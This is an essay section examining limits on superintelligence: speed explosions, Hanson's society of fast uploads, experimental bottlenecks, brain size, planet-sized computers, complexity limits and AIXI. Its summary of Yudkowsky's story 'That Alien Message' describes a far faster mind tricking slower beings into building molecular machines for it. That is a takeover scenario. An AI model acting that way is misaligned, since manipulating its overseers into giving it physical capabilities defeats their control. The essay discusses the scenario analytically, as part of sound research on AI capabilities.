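Speed alone may add little to what a mind can do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity", and a mind that is better in some deeper way "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living".

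Running a dog's mind faster would almost certainly not enable it to learn arithmetic. At least half a billion dogs are alive today, and together they live about a thousand years every minute without getting any closer to it. Most of what a dog learns dies with it, but even a single dog that lived for a thousand years would presumably just get to know its neighbourhood extremely well.

People, unlike dogs, accumulate knowledge. A person can write down a result, name it, use the name in the next thought and teach it to someone else, so later thinking can build on earlier results. Human brains have hardly changed in 40,000 years, and in that time people went from stone tools to transistors. A society of uploads running 1,000 times faster would do 40,000 years of thinking in 40 calendar years.

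This is a good reason to expect human-scale minds to make better use of speed than dogs would, but it does not show that they would eventually understand everything. If there is another threshold above language, a mind beyond it might regard a thousand years of fast human thought much as people regard a thousand years of fast dog thought. Vinge added that the dog might do better if someone cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up.

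### The speed explosion

Fast minds that design computers could make themselves faster still. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this idea the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are machines that initially think at human speed. After two years, they double the speed of computers and move onto the new ones. Their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four, so in theory the designers become infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, made roughly this argument in 1996, though he no longer endorses it.

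The argument assumes that there is no top speed, that every doubling takes the same amount of work, and that the designers never have to wait for anything that doesn't speed up along with them.

Chalmers accepts that physics imposes a top speed, but he thinks minds might become far faster than human ones because human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits. The present kind of chip could become perhaps two hundred times more efficient, which is fewer than eight doublings, though uploads could also run faster by using more energy.

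The work required per doubling has not stayed constant either. The research effort behind chips rose eighteenfold over about twenty doublings, or roughly 15% per doubling. If it kept rising at that rate, the series would add up to only a little under five years instead of four, because the designers' speed would grow much faster than the difficulty.

Waiting for hardware would matter more to a faster mind. In the original series the tenth doubling takes 34 hours, during which someone has to design, make and install the new chips. Suppose that making and installing each generation takes three calendar months, however fast the designers think. Ten doublings then take about six and a half years, and every later doubling takes at least three months. Speed would still grow about sixteenfold a year until it reached a physical limit, but it would no longer approach infinity by a fixed date.

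In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad warns against assuming that explosive growth will last. The human population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion. Thorstad mainly criticises predictions about intelligence, but a premise about computing speed could likewise hold for five doublings and fail by the twentieth.

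Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a speed explosion alone would produce minds that are very fast but no more intelligent than before. He also considers a version in which each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. Someone would have to improve the mind itself to get the extra 10%, because a faster chip would only make it run faster.

### Hanson's society of fast copies

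In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes in detail what a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", might be like. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and uses standard physics and economics to work out what would follow. He does not claim that such a society will exist. According to *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a review on a computer science blog, he put the odds at one in a thousand, and the reviewer thought even that was much too high.

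Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. The typical worker in his scenario runs at 1,000 times human speed. A robot body that felt natural to such a mind would be about a millimetre tall, and signal delays would feel 1,000 times longer. He estimates that two of these uploads could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers were within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes 100 microseconds to travel that distance and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. A signal to the other side of the Earth and back would seem to take well over a minute.

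If the hardware an upload needs is proportional to its speed, the same hardware can run one upload at 1,000 times ordinary speed or a thousand uploads at ordinary speed. Either way, it produces a thousand years of thought per calendar year. The single fast upload is better at work in which each step depends on the last, and it doesn't have to keep colleagues informed through speech, which is slow. Hanson suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lifetimes building one software system. Copies are better for work that can be divided into parts. In his scenario, short-lived copies do most of the work, each starting at the beginning of a working day and ending or retiring when the day is over.

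Copying would also relieve the burden of knowledge, because one upload could train for decades and every later copy would start out trained. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, makes a similar point about artificial researchers. The chip industry took more than forty years to increase its research effort eighteenfold. Someone with enough computers could increase the number of artificial researchers about twentyfold within hours, or within weeks if the computers still had to be installed.

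However, a thousand copies of one chemist would also share that chemist's weaknesses and tend to overlook the same things. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, so the society he describes might have many researchers but few different ways of thinking.

Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He does not believe that faster minds would add much to this growth. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's, three weeks would feel like 58 years, while an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. In subjective time, the typical worker in his scenario would therefore see slower economic growth than people do today.

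### Waiting for the physical world

Thinking faster does not make a crystal grow faster. Suppose that a project spends a share *s* of its time on experiments and the rest, 1 − *s*, on thought. If thought speeds up by a factor of *k* and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

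Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which they apply to programs that only partly divide among processors.

If a ten-year project includes two years of experiments that can't be sped up, then *s* = 0.2. Thinking 1,000 times faster shrinks the other eight years to three days. The project still takes two years and three days, so it is only about five times faster overall. Even faster thinking would hardly help, because the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*, which is five here.

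| Share of time spent on experiments | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Thought a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Pure mathematics is near the top of this table. Medicine is much lower, because a study of five-year survival takes five years. Even programmers would have to wait, because ordinary computers would not speed up with their users. A test that runs for an hour would seem to take six weeks. Hanson therefore expects uploads to avoid software that has to run one step after another.

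Genewein and colleagues use the term "embodied bottleneck" for the need to check new concepts against physical reality. An AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it could confirm them only as fast as physical processes allow. Chemical reactions take time, and so does moving heavy objects. Living organisms and the weather are too complicated to simulate precisely over long periods, so researchers have to observe them directly.

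The report connects this bottleneck with a suspicion that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form really new concepts without learning from raw observations. If so, machine intelligence might grow no faster than experimental science. Uploads should not have this problem, since people do form new concepts, but they would have to test those concepts in the same laboratories. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an open question.

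The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that the project runs the same experiments in the same order. Suppose the two years consist of eight three-month experiments, each with two possible results, and each result determines what to try next. With enough laboratories, the uploads could prepare for every sequence of results and run all 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 experiments at once. If copies shared the extra planning, they would finish in a little over three months, nearly forty times faster than the original project. This takes 32 times as many experiments, and it works only if the uploads can list every possible result beforehand, because a surprising result would still add another three months.

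While an upload waits for a result, it can run slowly, which is cheap. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that slowing down stops saving much money only when storing the mind in memory costs more than running it. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at a ten-billionth of human speed. An upload running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced little more than a year.

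### Whether better thinking needs fewer experiments

More thought might also reduce the number of experiments needed. Vinge observed that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Evolution tests every variation on real animals, whereas an engineer can reject most bad designs before building anything. Uploads with centuries to think between experiments could presumably reject many more.

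Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is an extreme version of this idea. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, notices that stars are changing in brightness, one each second. The changes encode a picture and stop after about four million bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third some time after that. By then physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and the later pictures look almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humans eventually trick them into building molecular machines. This all happens within three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity, a speed-up of about sixty billion times.

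In the story's moral, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not prefer it to Newton's theory. He accepts that data limits how much a mind can learn, since one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But four million bits could in principle distinguish between an astronomical number of theories, and people learn far less from data than this limit allows.

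A computational physicist who blogs as titotal tested the claim about the apple. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of under 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. The post gives their acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared, which is about ten times too low. Even at the corrected acceleration, each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, which no webcam could detect. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to use a very heavy ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind.

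The video might even count against Newton's theory. Two falling apples move in parallel rather than towards each other, so a mind that knew nothing of the Earth would have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple was pulling them from out of view. A camera in an accelerating spaceship would record the same thing. Physicists relied on much finer evidence to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. Extra frames of the video would not provide that evidence. titotal compares them to photographs taken in a dark room with the lens cap on, which contain little information however many pixels they have.

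The spaceship example partly supports Yudkowsky, because Einstein built general relativity on the resemblance between gravity and acceleration. A very fast thinker could notice the resemblance and write down the theory as one possibility among many. But an engineer needs to know which possibility is true, and cannot learn that from the apple. The humans in *That Alien Message* also rely on experiments. They read the senders' physics papers, learn more from them than the senders had, and then send orders to the senders' laboratories.

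The story therefore better supports the idea that fast minds could learn more from existing data. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome without doing an experiment of his own, and fast uploads could read every published paper looking for such links. They might make many discoveries in their first months, then slow down as they used up the existing results and had to wait for new ones.

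Choosing experiments well can also greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose 1,024 explanations are equally likely. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average, whereas tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations would take ten. If each experiment gives only a yes-or-no result, no amount of thought could reduce the average below ten. Researchers often cannot design tests that split the possibilities in half, because they first have to isolate the thing they want to measure, as Cavendish did.

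If only a fraction *f* of the original experiment time is necessary, the overall speed-up becomes 1/(*fs* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). For the project with *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 1,000, cutting experiment time to a tenth raises the speed-up from 5 to 48. To reach 100, the uploads would have to eliminate about 95% of the experiment time. For forecasting how fast such a society would progress, *k* therefore matters less than how many experiments thought can replace, which probably varies enormously between fields.

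### Whether an unchanged mind would stagnate

The discussion so far assumes that an upload can think productively for as long as its computer runs. Vinge doubted this, guessing that a mind running a million times faster than a human one "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 subjective years. Hanson expects the decline to come much sooner in subjective time. He argues that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within a few subjective centuries an upload could no longer compete with younger ones. At a speed-up of 1,000, three subjective centuries pass in less than four months of outside time.

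Both are guesses, since nobody has lived even 150 years and it is hard to tell how much of old people's rigidity comes from experience and how much from ageing cells. Running out of memory is probably not the first problem. Zheng and Meister calculated that a champion memoriser would memorise less than 4 gigabytes in a century. At that rate, filling the brain's estimated 50 terabytes would take more than a million years.

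Uploads could avoid individual stagnation by restarting from saved copies. Hanson thinks they could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes. But a copy saved at forty would have to learn from books and colleagues what the original learned over the next two hundred years. Three productive centuries are seven or eight times as long as a human career, so each upload could master considerably more than a human scientist. If knowledge kept growing, a field would eventually take more than three centuries to learn, and uploads would have to specialise as people have.

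It is harder to say whether the whole society would stagnate. New people have always brought different temperaments to human science, as well as fresh perspectives. Restoring old copies of the same thousand people would provide fresh perspectives but not much variety. The society could add new minds by scanning more people or raising children in software. But a million subjective years is about two hundred times as long as people have had writing, and no one has any evidence about whether a culture can remain inventive for that long.

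### Uploads that alter their own minds

Uploads might modify their own minds. Hanson assumes that they could make only a limited set of tweaks, because brains are complicated and people understand them poorly. He also guesses, based on the lengths of earlier periods of history, that the age of uploads would last a year or two before something else replaced it. But uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience that as one or two thousand years, in which they could research minds.

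Redesigning minds may be among the fields that speed would help most, because most of the experiments would run inside the computer and researchers would spend almost no time waiting for the outside world. An upload could alter a copy of itself, let the copy live for ten subjective years, and have the result in under four days.

The research could still fail. A brain may not divide into modules with simple interfaces, in which case each change could force many others. The altered copies would also be people, and a society might refuse to create thousands of damaged ones to find an improvement. If the research failed, speed and copying would only bring forward what a human civilisation could have achieved in an extremely long time. Bostrom's claim that fast minds have the same indirect reach as better ones depends on the research succeeding. An obvious change to try would be adding memory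 and connections, but an upload that added enough of them would no longer be a human-scale mind.

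## What a much larger mind could and could not do

A mind with many times the memory and connections of a human brain might think no faster than a person. Its advantages would then have to come from how much it could think about at once.

Working memory is the clearest example. Four items form six pairs, few enough for a person to notice how each item affects the others. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and the designer of the undivided machine with 100 parts needed about twenty years to check them one by one. A mind that held all 100 parts in working memory might notice a conflict between two of them as easily as a person notices that two jigsaw pieces don't fit.

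A larger mind could also hold more knowledge. Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome because he happened to have read papers on both, but a mind that knew every paper would not have to rely on luck. Such a mind might also grasp the proof of the classification of finite simple groups as a whole. A human-scale mind, however fast it ran, would have forgotten most of the early pages by the time it reached the end.

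Genewein and colleagues list memory as an advantage of digital minds that grows with computing power, and note that AI systems have already memorised large parts of the internet. They also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that limited communication is useful in some ways, because people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to compress what they know into concepts. A machine without that limit might never learn to form such concepts, or might form very different ones. Training on human writing seems to give machines many human concepts anyway, though it is unclear whether this is enough.

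### Wolfram on bigger brains

Wolfram's essay starts from an idea he calls computational irreducibility. Many systems, including some with very simple rules, have no general shortcut for predicting what they will do, so one has to follow their rules step by step. Predicting the state of such a system after a million steps takes about as much computation as the system itself does in those steps. By contrast, anyone who knows how long one swing of a pendulum takes can work out where it will be after a million swings without following any of them.

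Irreducible systems still have some regularities that let people predict part of their behaviour without working through every step. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. Nobody could follow every molecule of air in a tyre, for example, but a simple law relates the tyre's pressure to its temperature. He argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets, and that science and technology advance by finding more of them. This does not establish how many are useful or how hard they are to find.

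Wolfram also proposes a Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that above a low threshold, nearly all systems can perform equally sophisticated computations. If this conjecture is right, a bigger brain cannot do a more advanced kind of computation than a smaller one, which fits with Deutsch's universality. Wolfram thinks brains do something narrower than computation in general. They turn large amounts of sensory data into a few decisions, using whatever shortcuts they have found, and a bigger brain would have room for more shortcuts.

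Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, which Wolfram treats as a rough count of everyday concepts. Today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", clusters of internal activity that form in response to similar inputs. Most of them match no word in any language. Wolfram asks whether they are useful concepts or only by-products of compressing the data. Each cluster feeds into the next layer of the network, but that does not make it useful anywhere else. Counting words also underestimates how many concepts people have, since they recognise thousands of faces and tunes that they could not describe.

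He expects a bigger brain of the same general design to have a larger vocabulary, so it could say in one word what people have to say in a phrase. Its language would be quicker but more rigid and slower to learn, like technical jargon. With more working memory, it could follow sentences nested far more deeply than the one about the mouse, the cat and the dog. It could probably also control more things at once. People learned to fly helicopters by hand, but they never managed to fly quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital flight controllers handled most of the control.

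The bigger gains would come from abstraction. Doubling is an operation on numbers, and "do it ten times" is an operation on operations. Another operation could act on that one, and so on. Wolfram has watched people learn such ideas in the programming language he designs. They usually need to work through particular cases for months or years to get comfortable at one level, and can then move up only one more. He suspects a brain with more capacity could go further. It could also make what he calls grand analogies, which require knowledge of widely separated fields, such as applying an idea from relativity to biological evolution. He thinks this is where a bigger brain could do something fundamentally beyond people.

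He does not expect a bigger brain to overcome irreducibility, because there will always be processes that no brain can shortcut, and brains are bad at running long computations step by step. His example of something too abstract for people is combinators, a notation more than a century old that can express any computation with a few symbols. Most people find it almost impossible to understand, and he suspects that every brain-like system would. Having several streams of thought at once would take a different design, not just more neurons. A bigger brain might also decide more slowly, because it would have more data to process.

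Much of this is informed guesswork, and Wolfram acknowledges that nobody knows how many concepts would be useful. Some knowledge that only a bigger brain could reach might never affect a practical decision. But he adds that irreducibility guarantees surprises, which can make obscure knowledge important.

### Bees, elephants and people

Biologists can compare brains that differ in size by a factor of millions. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a honeybee has almost a million neurons in about a cubic millimetre of brain, and some tiny wasps and beetles fly and mate with 10,000 brain cells or fewer. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* says bees navigate mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do. Researchers have also found tool use, face recognition, a sense of number and learning by observation in insects (Chittka, Giurfa and Riffell, 2019, *The Mechanisms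 of Insect Cognition*).

*Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* claims that large mammals have behavioural repertoires not much larger than those of insects, even though their brains are a million times bigger. Many of the extra neurons may do more of the same work, such as controlling bigger muscles, making the senses more precise or storing more memories. But a list of behaviours is a poor measure of what an animal can achieve, since building a nest and building a computer could each count as one item.

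An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kilograms, three times as much as a human brain, and has three times as many neurons. *The elephant brain in numbers* found that 97.5% of the elephant's 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex is more than twice as heavy as a person's but has about a third as many neurons, 5.6 billion compared with 16.3 billion in a person's. Elephants have good long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors.

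The location of neurons in the brain seems to matter at least as much as their number. Brain size still matters, since *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites research that found a strong relationship across species between absolute brain size and both self-control and general cognitive ability. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that intelligence correlates closely only with the number of neurons in the cortex combined with how fast they work.

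As brains grow, it is hard to improve both the connections between neurons and the speed of signals. A brain with 100 times as many neurons would need 10,000 times as many connections to link every neuron directly to every other. Large brains instead divide into modules with few long-distance links between them. In most mammals, the neurons also become larger and further apart, so signals take longer. A neuron could send signals faster through a thicker axon, the fibre that carries them, but doubling the axon's width doubles its energy use and increases the signal's speed by only about 40%. According to an estimate in Scientific American, a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a bee's.

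Primates avoid part of this problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. But axons cannot shrink much further. An axon about 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few of the gates that produce its signals that a single gate opening by accident can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked this out with colleagues, expects diminishing returns from bigger brains but doubts there is a hard limit.

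A machine could send signals with light instead of axons. Light travels millions of times faster than a signal in a neuron, so such a mind could be far larger than a brain before it had similar trouble with delays.

### The trade-off between size and speed

A signal travelling at 10 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 15 milliseconds. Light travels 4,500 kilometres in that time, so a mind wider than the Moon could run at human speed and still be as well synchronised as a human brain. A mind running a million times faster could be at most 4.5 metres wide, the distance light travels in 15 nanoseconds, to be equally well synchronised. At *k* times human speed, the limit is 4,500/*k* kilometres.

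| Speed-up | Greatest width | Volume, in human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 km | 3 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 4.5 km | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 1 million | 4.5 m | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 15 cm | about 1 |

Doubling a mind's speed halves its maximum width and cuts its maximum volume to an eighth. If the parts are packed equally densely and each works twice as fast, the whole mind does a quarter as much computing per second. The largest possible mind at human speed could therefore do a trillion times as much computing per second as the largest one running a million times faster, but each line of thought would take a million times longer.

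The widths in the table depend on which brain process sets the standard for speed. Some neurons send signals at 100 metres per second, and using that speed as the standard would make every width ten times smaller. Sandberg instead uses the time the human mind needs to act as a whole, a tenth of a second or more, and concludes that a mind at human speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across.

Heat may limit size sooner than delay does. A ball twice as wide produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to shed it. By Sandberg's formula, a ball that produces one watt per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface reaches 1,000 kelvin at a radius of 170 kilometres. A human brain produces about 20 watts in 1.4 litres, or 14,000 watts per cubic metre. At that rate, the ball would reach the same temperature at a radius of 12 metres. Larger minds would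 need radiators, pumped coolant, or computers that waste very little energy.

### Jupiter brains

Some futurists call a computer the size of a planet a "Jupiter brain". Sandberg designed one on paper and named it Zeus. It is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Each processor is 0.3 millimetres across, so that light can cross it in the picosecond (a trillionth of a second) the processor takes to switch.

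About one in a hundred of the connections in Zeus is long-distance, but these take up nearly all of its volume. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface. Animal brains have a milder version of this problem, with wiring taking up a larger share of the volume in larger brains. Sandberg puts the number of processors at 5 × 10³⁷, but the dimensions he gives leave room for only about 5 × 10²⁸.

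Zeus would operate at 4 kelvin, where its surface could radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts into space. That limits it to erasing 2.6 × 10³² bits per second, or about 5,000 for each of its 5 × 10²⁸ processors. Because each processor switches a trillion times a second, almost all of the computing would have to be reversible.

Sandberg measures delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one of its parts takes to complete a step. He gets about one for the human brain. His other two designs are Uranos, a swarm of computers orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance, and Chronos, a ball of extremely dense quark matter.

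| System | Typical time for a signal to cross | Steps one part completes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Zeus | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 11 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | 0.4 milliseconds | about 10²⁰ |

Chronos is by far the least plausible. It packs about 250,000 times the Sun's mass into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres. That much matter would normally collapse into a black hole while its radius was still thousands of times greater, and Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent this.

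In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson doubts that anything with such delays could be a single mind, because much of it would not know the current situation. The objection is weak for a Zeus that thinks at human speed, since a signal could cross it faster than a person can react. If Zeus thought a million times faster, the same crossing would seem to take eleven hours.

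Sandberg answers that the human mind is also slow as a whole. The brain's low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly on their own, and slower high-level systems intervene when necessary. People feel that they consciously decide on actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. He suggests that a much larger mind could have more layers, with a very slow one at the top, and still experience itself as one mind.

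This answers the question of unity well, but it gives up part of the appeal of size. If the top layer receives only summaries, no part of the mind holds all the details together, and a conflict between two details on opposite sides of Zeus could go unnoticed. Such a mind would resemble a far better connected research community. Sandberg considers a million bits per second a modest rate for each of Zeus's connections, while speech carries about 39 bits per second.

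### Henson's fast communities

Communities of fast uploads face the same trade-off. At a speed-up of a million, a signal sent around the Earth would seem to take a day and a half. A reply from the Moon would seem to take a month, and one from the far side of the Earth's orbit 63 years. Henson's figures are higher, and he gives 2,169 years for the last. He assumes that people in conversation will not want to wait more than two subjective seconds for a signal to go out and back, so no two of them can be more than 300 metres apart.

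Henson then estimates how many uploads could live that close together. In his estimate, each upload runs on a computer about the size of a coffee cup, and the computers form a single layer on a sphere 300 metres wide, which has room for 28 million of them. Each computer would use 20 kilowatts, so he puts the whole community in the deep ocean, where cold water could carry the heat away.

Running ten times faster makes the sphere ten times narrower and its surface 100 times smaller. A community with a speed-up of 100,000 could have 2.8 billion members, while one with a speed-up of 100 million could have only 2,800. Henson suggests that people would compete to be fast, which would push them into ever smaller communities.

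Commenters on his essay pointed out that fast people could work on other projects while they waited, and that small communities could keep founding new ones. Science does not always need conversation either, since European scholars worked together when letters took weeks. But none of this would let a single mind spread out, because most thoughts could not be completed if signals between parts of the mind took weeks.

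### What more computing cannot do

Suppose a larger mind has a trillion times as much computing power as a human-scale one. How much this helps depends on how quickly the computation needed grows with the size of the problem.

| Task | Work for *n* items | What a trillion times more computing allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read every paper | *n* | A trillion times as many papers |
| Compare every pair of ideas | about *n*² | A million times as many ideas |
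| Compare every group of three | about *n*³ | Ten thousand times as many ideas |
| Try every combination of two-way choices | 2ⁿ | 40 more choices |

The gain in the last row is only 40 choices because each extra choice doubles the work, and 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. If people could test every combination of 60 interdependent parts, the larger mind could test every combination of 100. Quantum computers can search *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, so the same increase in power would let a quantum computer handle 80 more parts. A much larger mind would therefore be very good at finding connections between known ideas but not much better than people at blind search.

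Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most of them believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that, in the worst case, the work needed to solve a standard NP-hard problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of this hypothesis among recent results from AI systems. If one of the refutations holds up, some NP-hard problems will be easier than most experts thought, though trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices will still take 2ⁿ steps.

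The limits also apply to the worst cases, and people often find good approximate answers with far less work. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force fails even in chess, where programs improved by searching more cleverly. A larger mind might help most by discovering such methods, but nobody can calculate how many it would find.

A larger mind has the least advantage in work where each step depends on the one before, because its extra parts can't start on later steps until the earlier ones are finished. Greater speed would help, but a faster mind has to be smaller.

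Chaos also limits forecasts, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If errors double every *τ* days, an initial error of size *δ* grows to size Δ in *τ* log₂(Δ/*δ*) days. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, which would extend the useful forecast by about twenty days. Measurements a million times more precise would extend it by about forty.

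Better measurements get expensive quickly, since placing weather stations a thousand times closer together in all three dimensions takes a billion times as many. In the real atmosphere, unlike in this example, errors in small gusts also double much faster than errors in whole storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the last. A larger mind could make better use of the data it had, but it could not deduce the measurements that nobody took.

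A much larger mind could control some systems that it couldn't predict, if it had enough sensors and the power to act. People do this when they balance a broomstick on a hand. They can't predict which way it will be leaning in a minute, but they can keep it upright by constantly correcting it.

For other problems, no general method exists. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop, and his proof applies to any mind that works by computation, however large. A larger mind could settle more cases, for instance by watching programs run for longer. Kurt Gödel discovered a similar limit in logic, which is that any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. These results rarely hinder engineers, because they can usually write a program that provably stops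 when they need one.

Genewein and colleagues group the limits on superintelligence under six headings. The right-hand column of the table below gives an estimate of what a larger mind could do about each.

| Limit | Example | What greater size would do |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light and the energy needed to erase a bit | Make delays and cooling harder to manage |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies | Improve simulations, and so replace some experiments |
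| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Improve the plan but not remove the cost |
| Ignorance | Imprecise measurements and missing facts | Get more out of the data that exist |
| Complexity | Searches that grow exponentially | Add a few variables, or find better methods |
| Logic | Turing's and Gödel's results | Settle more individual cases, but never all of them |

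They warn that it is hard to use these limits to predict particular achievements, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

### AIXI as an upper bound

Mathematicians can also describe a mind that no other could beat, at least on average. Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, devised AIXI, an imaginary agent that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program *l* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops the programs that make wrong predictions and uses the rest to choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

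A simpler task shows how fast such a learner could be. Suppose it has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and always chooses the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, which starts at no more than 1. If a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence, that program keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

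Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. By this measure, no agent can score higher than AIXI. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine of any size could run it. Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing, though the crude versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each equal gain in intelligence.

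If Newton's theory and Einstein's predicted exactly the same pixels in a video of a falling apple, even AIXI could not use the video to choose between them. It could only favour the theory with the shorter program.

The bound is also a rough guide to real minds. AIXI is best on average over every computable world, including vast numbers that nobody will ever encounter, so a more specialised mind could outperform it in ours. Its starting weights depend on the language the programs are written in. It also cannot model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this last problem.

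### A difference in kind or in degree

Language is the best evidence that greater size can produce a new kind of mind. People can combine words into an unlimited number of new sentences, and cats apparently cannot. Wolfram notes that the human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, far more than a cat's, and asks what might become possible with 100 trillion. He adds that artificial neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds as they grew. According to Scientific American, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 20 to 40 billion neurons and people have 86 billion. If having two to four times as many neurons helped primates go from using sticks to making transistors, having a thousand times as many might have an equally dramatic effect.

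A more direct argument is that some explanations might not break into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind. Suppose that understanding a mechanism means seeing how forty things affect one another at once, and that no smaller group of them makes sense by itself. A mind that could hold all forty in working memory could see why the mechanism works, but a person could not, even with more time and paper.

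Those who think the difference is one of degree can reply that nobody has produced such an explanation. Wolfram finds that most higher abstractions do not feel different in structure once he understands them, because the same patterns of reasoning apply to new material. He recalls exceptions, such as his shock at discovering that simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, but people got used to that. He also says that people now need only education, not a bigger brain, to understand ideas in his programming language that once seemed obscure.

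Some thresholds may also be illusions. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that at least some sudden jumps in AI ability come from how researchers measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps and every step must be right. If a system's success rate on each step rises gradually from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%.

Comparisons between animals cannot decide the matter, because brains that differ in size differ in other ways too. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people but nothing like human language. People also have tens of thousands of years of accumulated culture, without which a human brain would achieve much less. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which the number of neurons in the human cortex varied by 100% or more between individuals. Nobody has shown that people with the most neurons can understand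 things the others could never learn.

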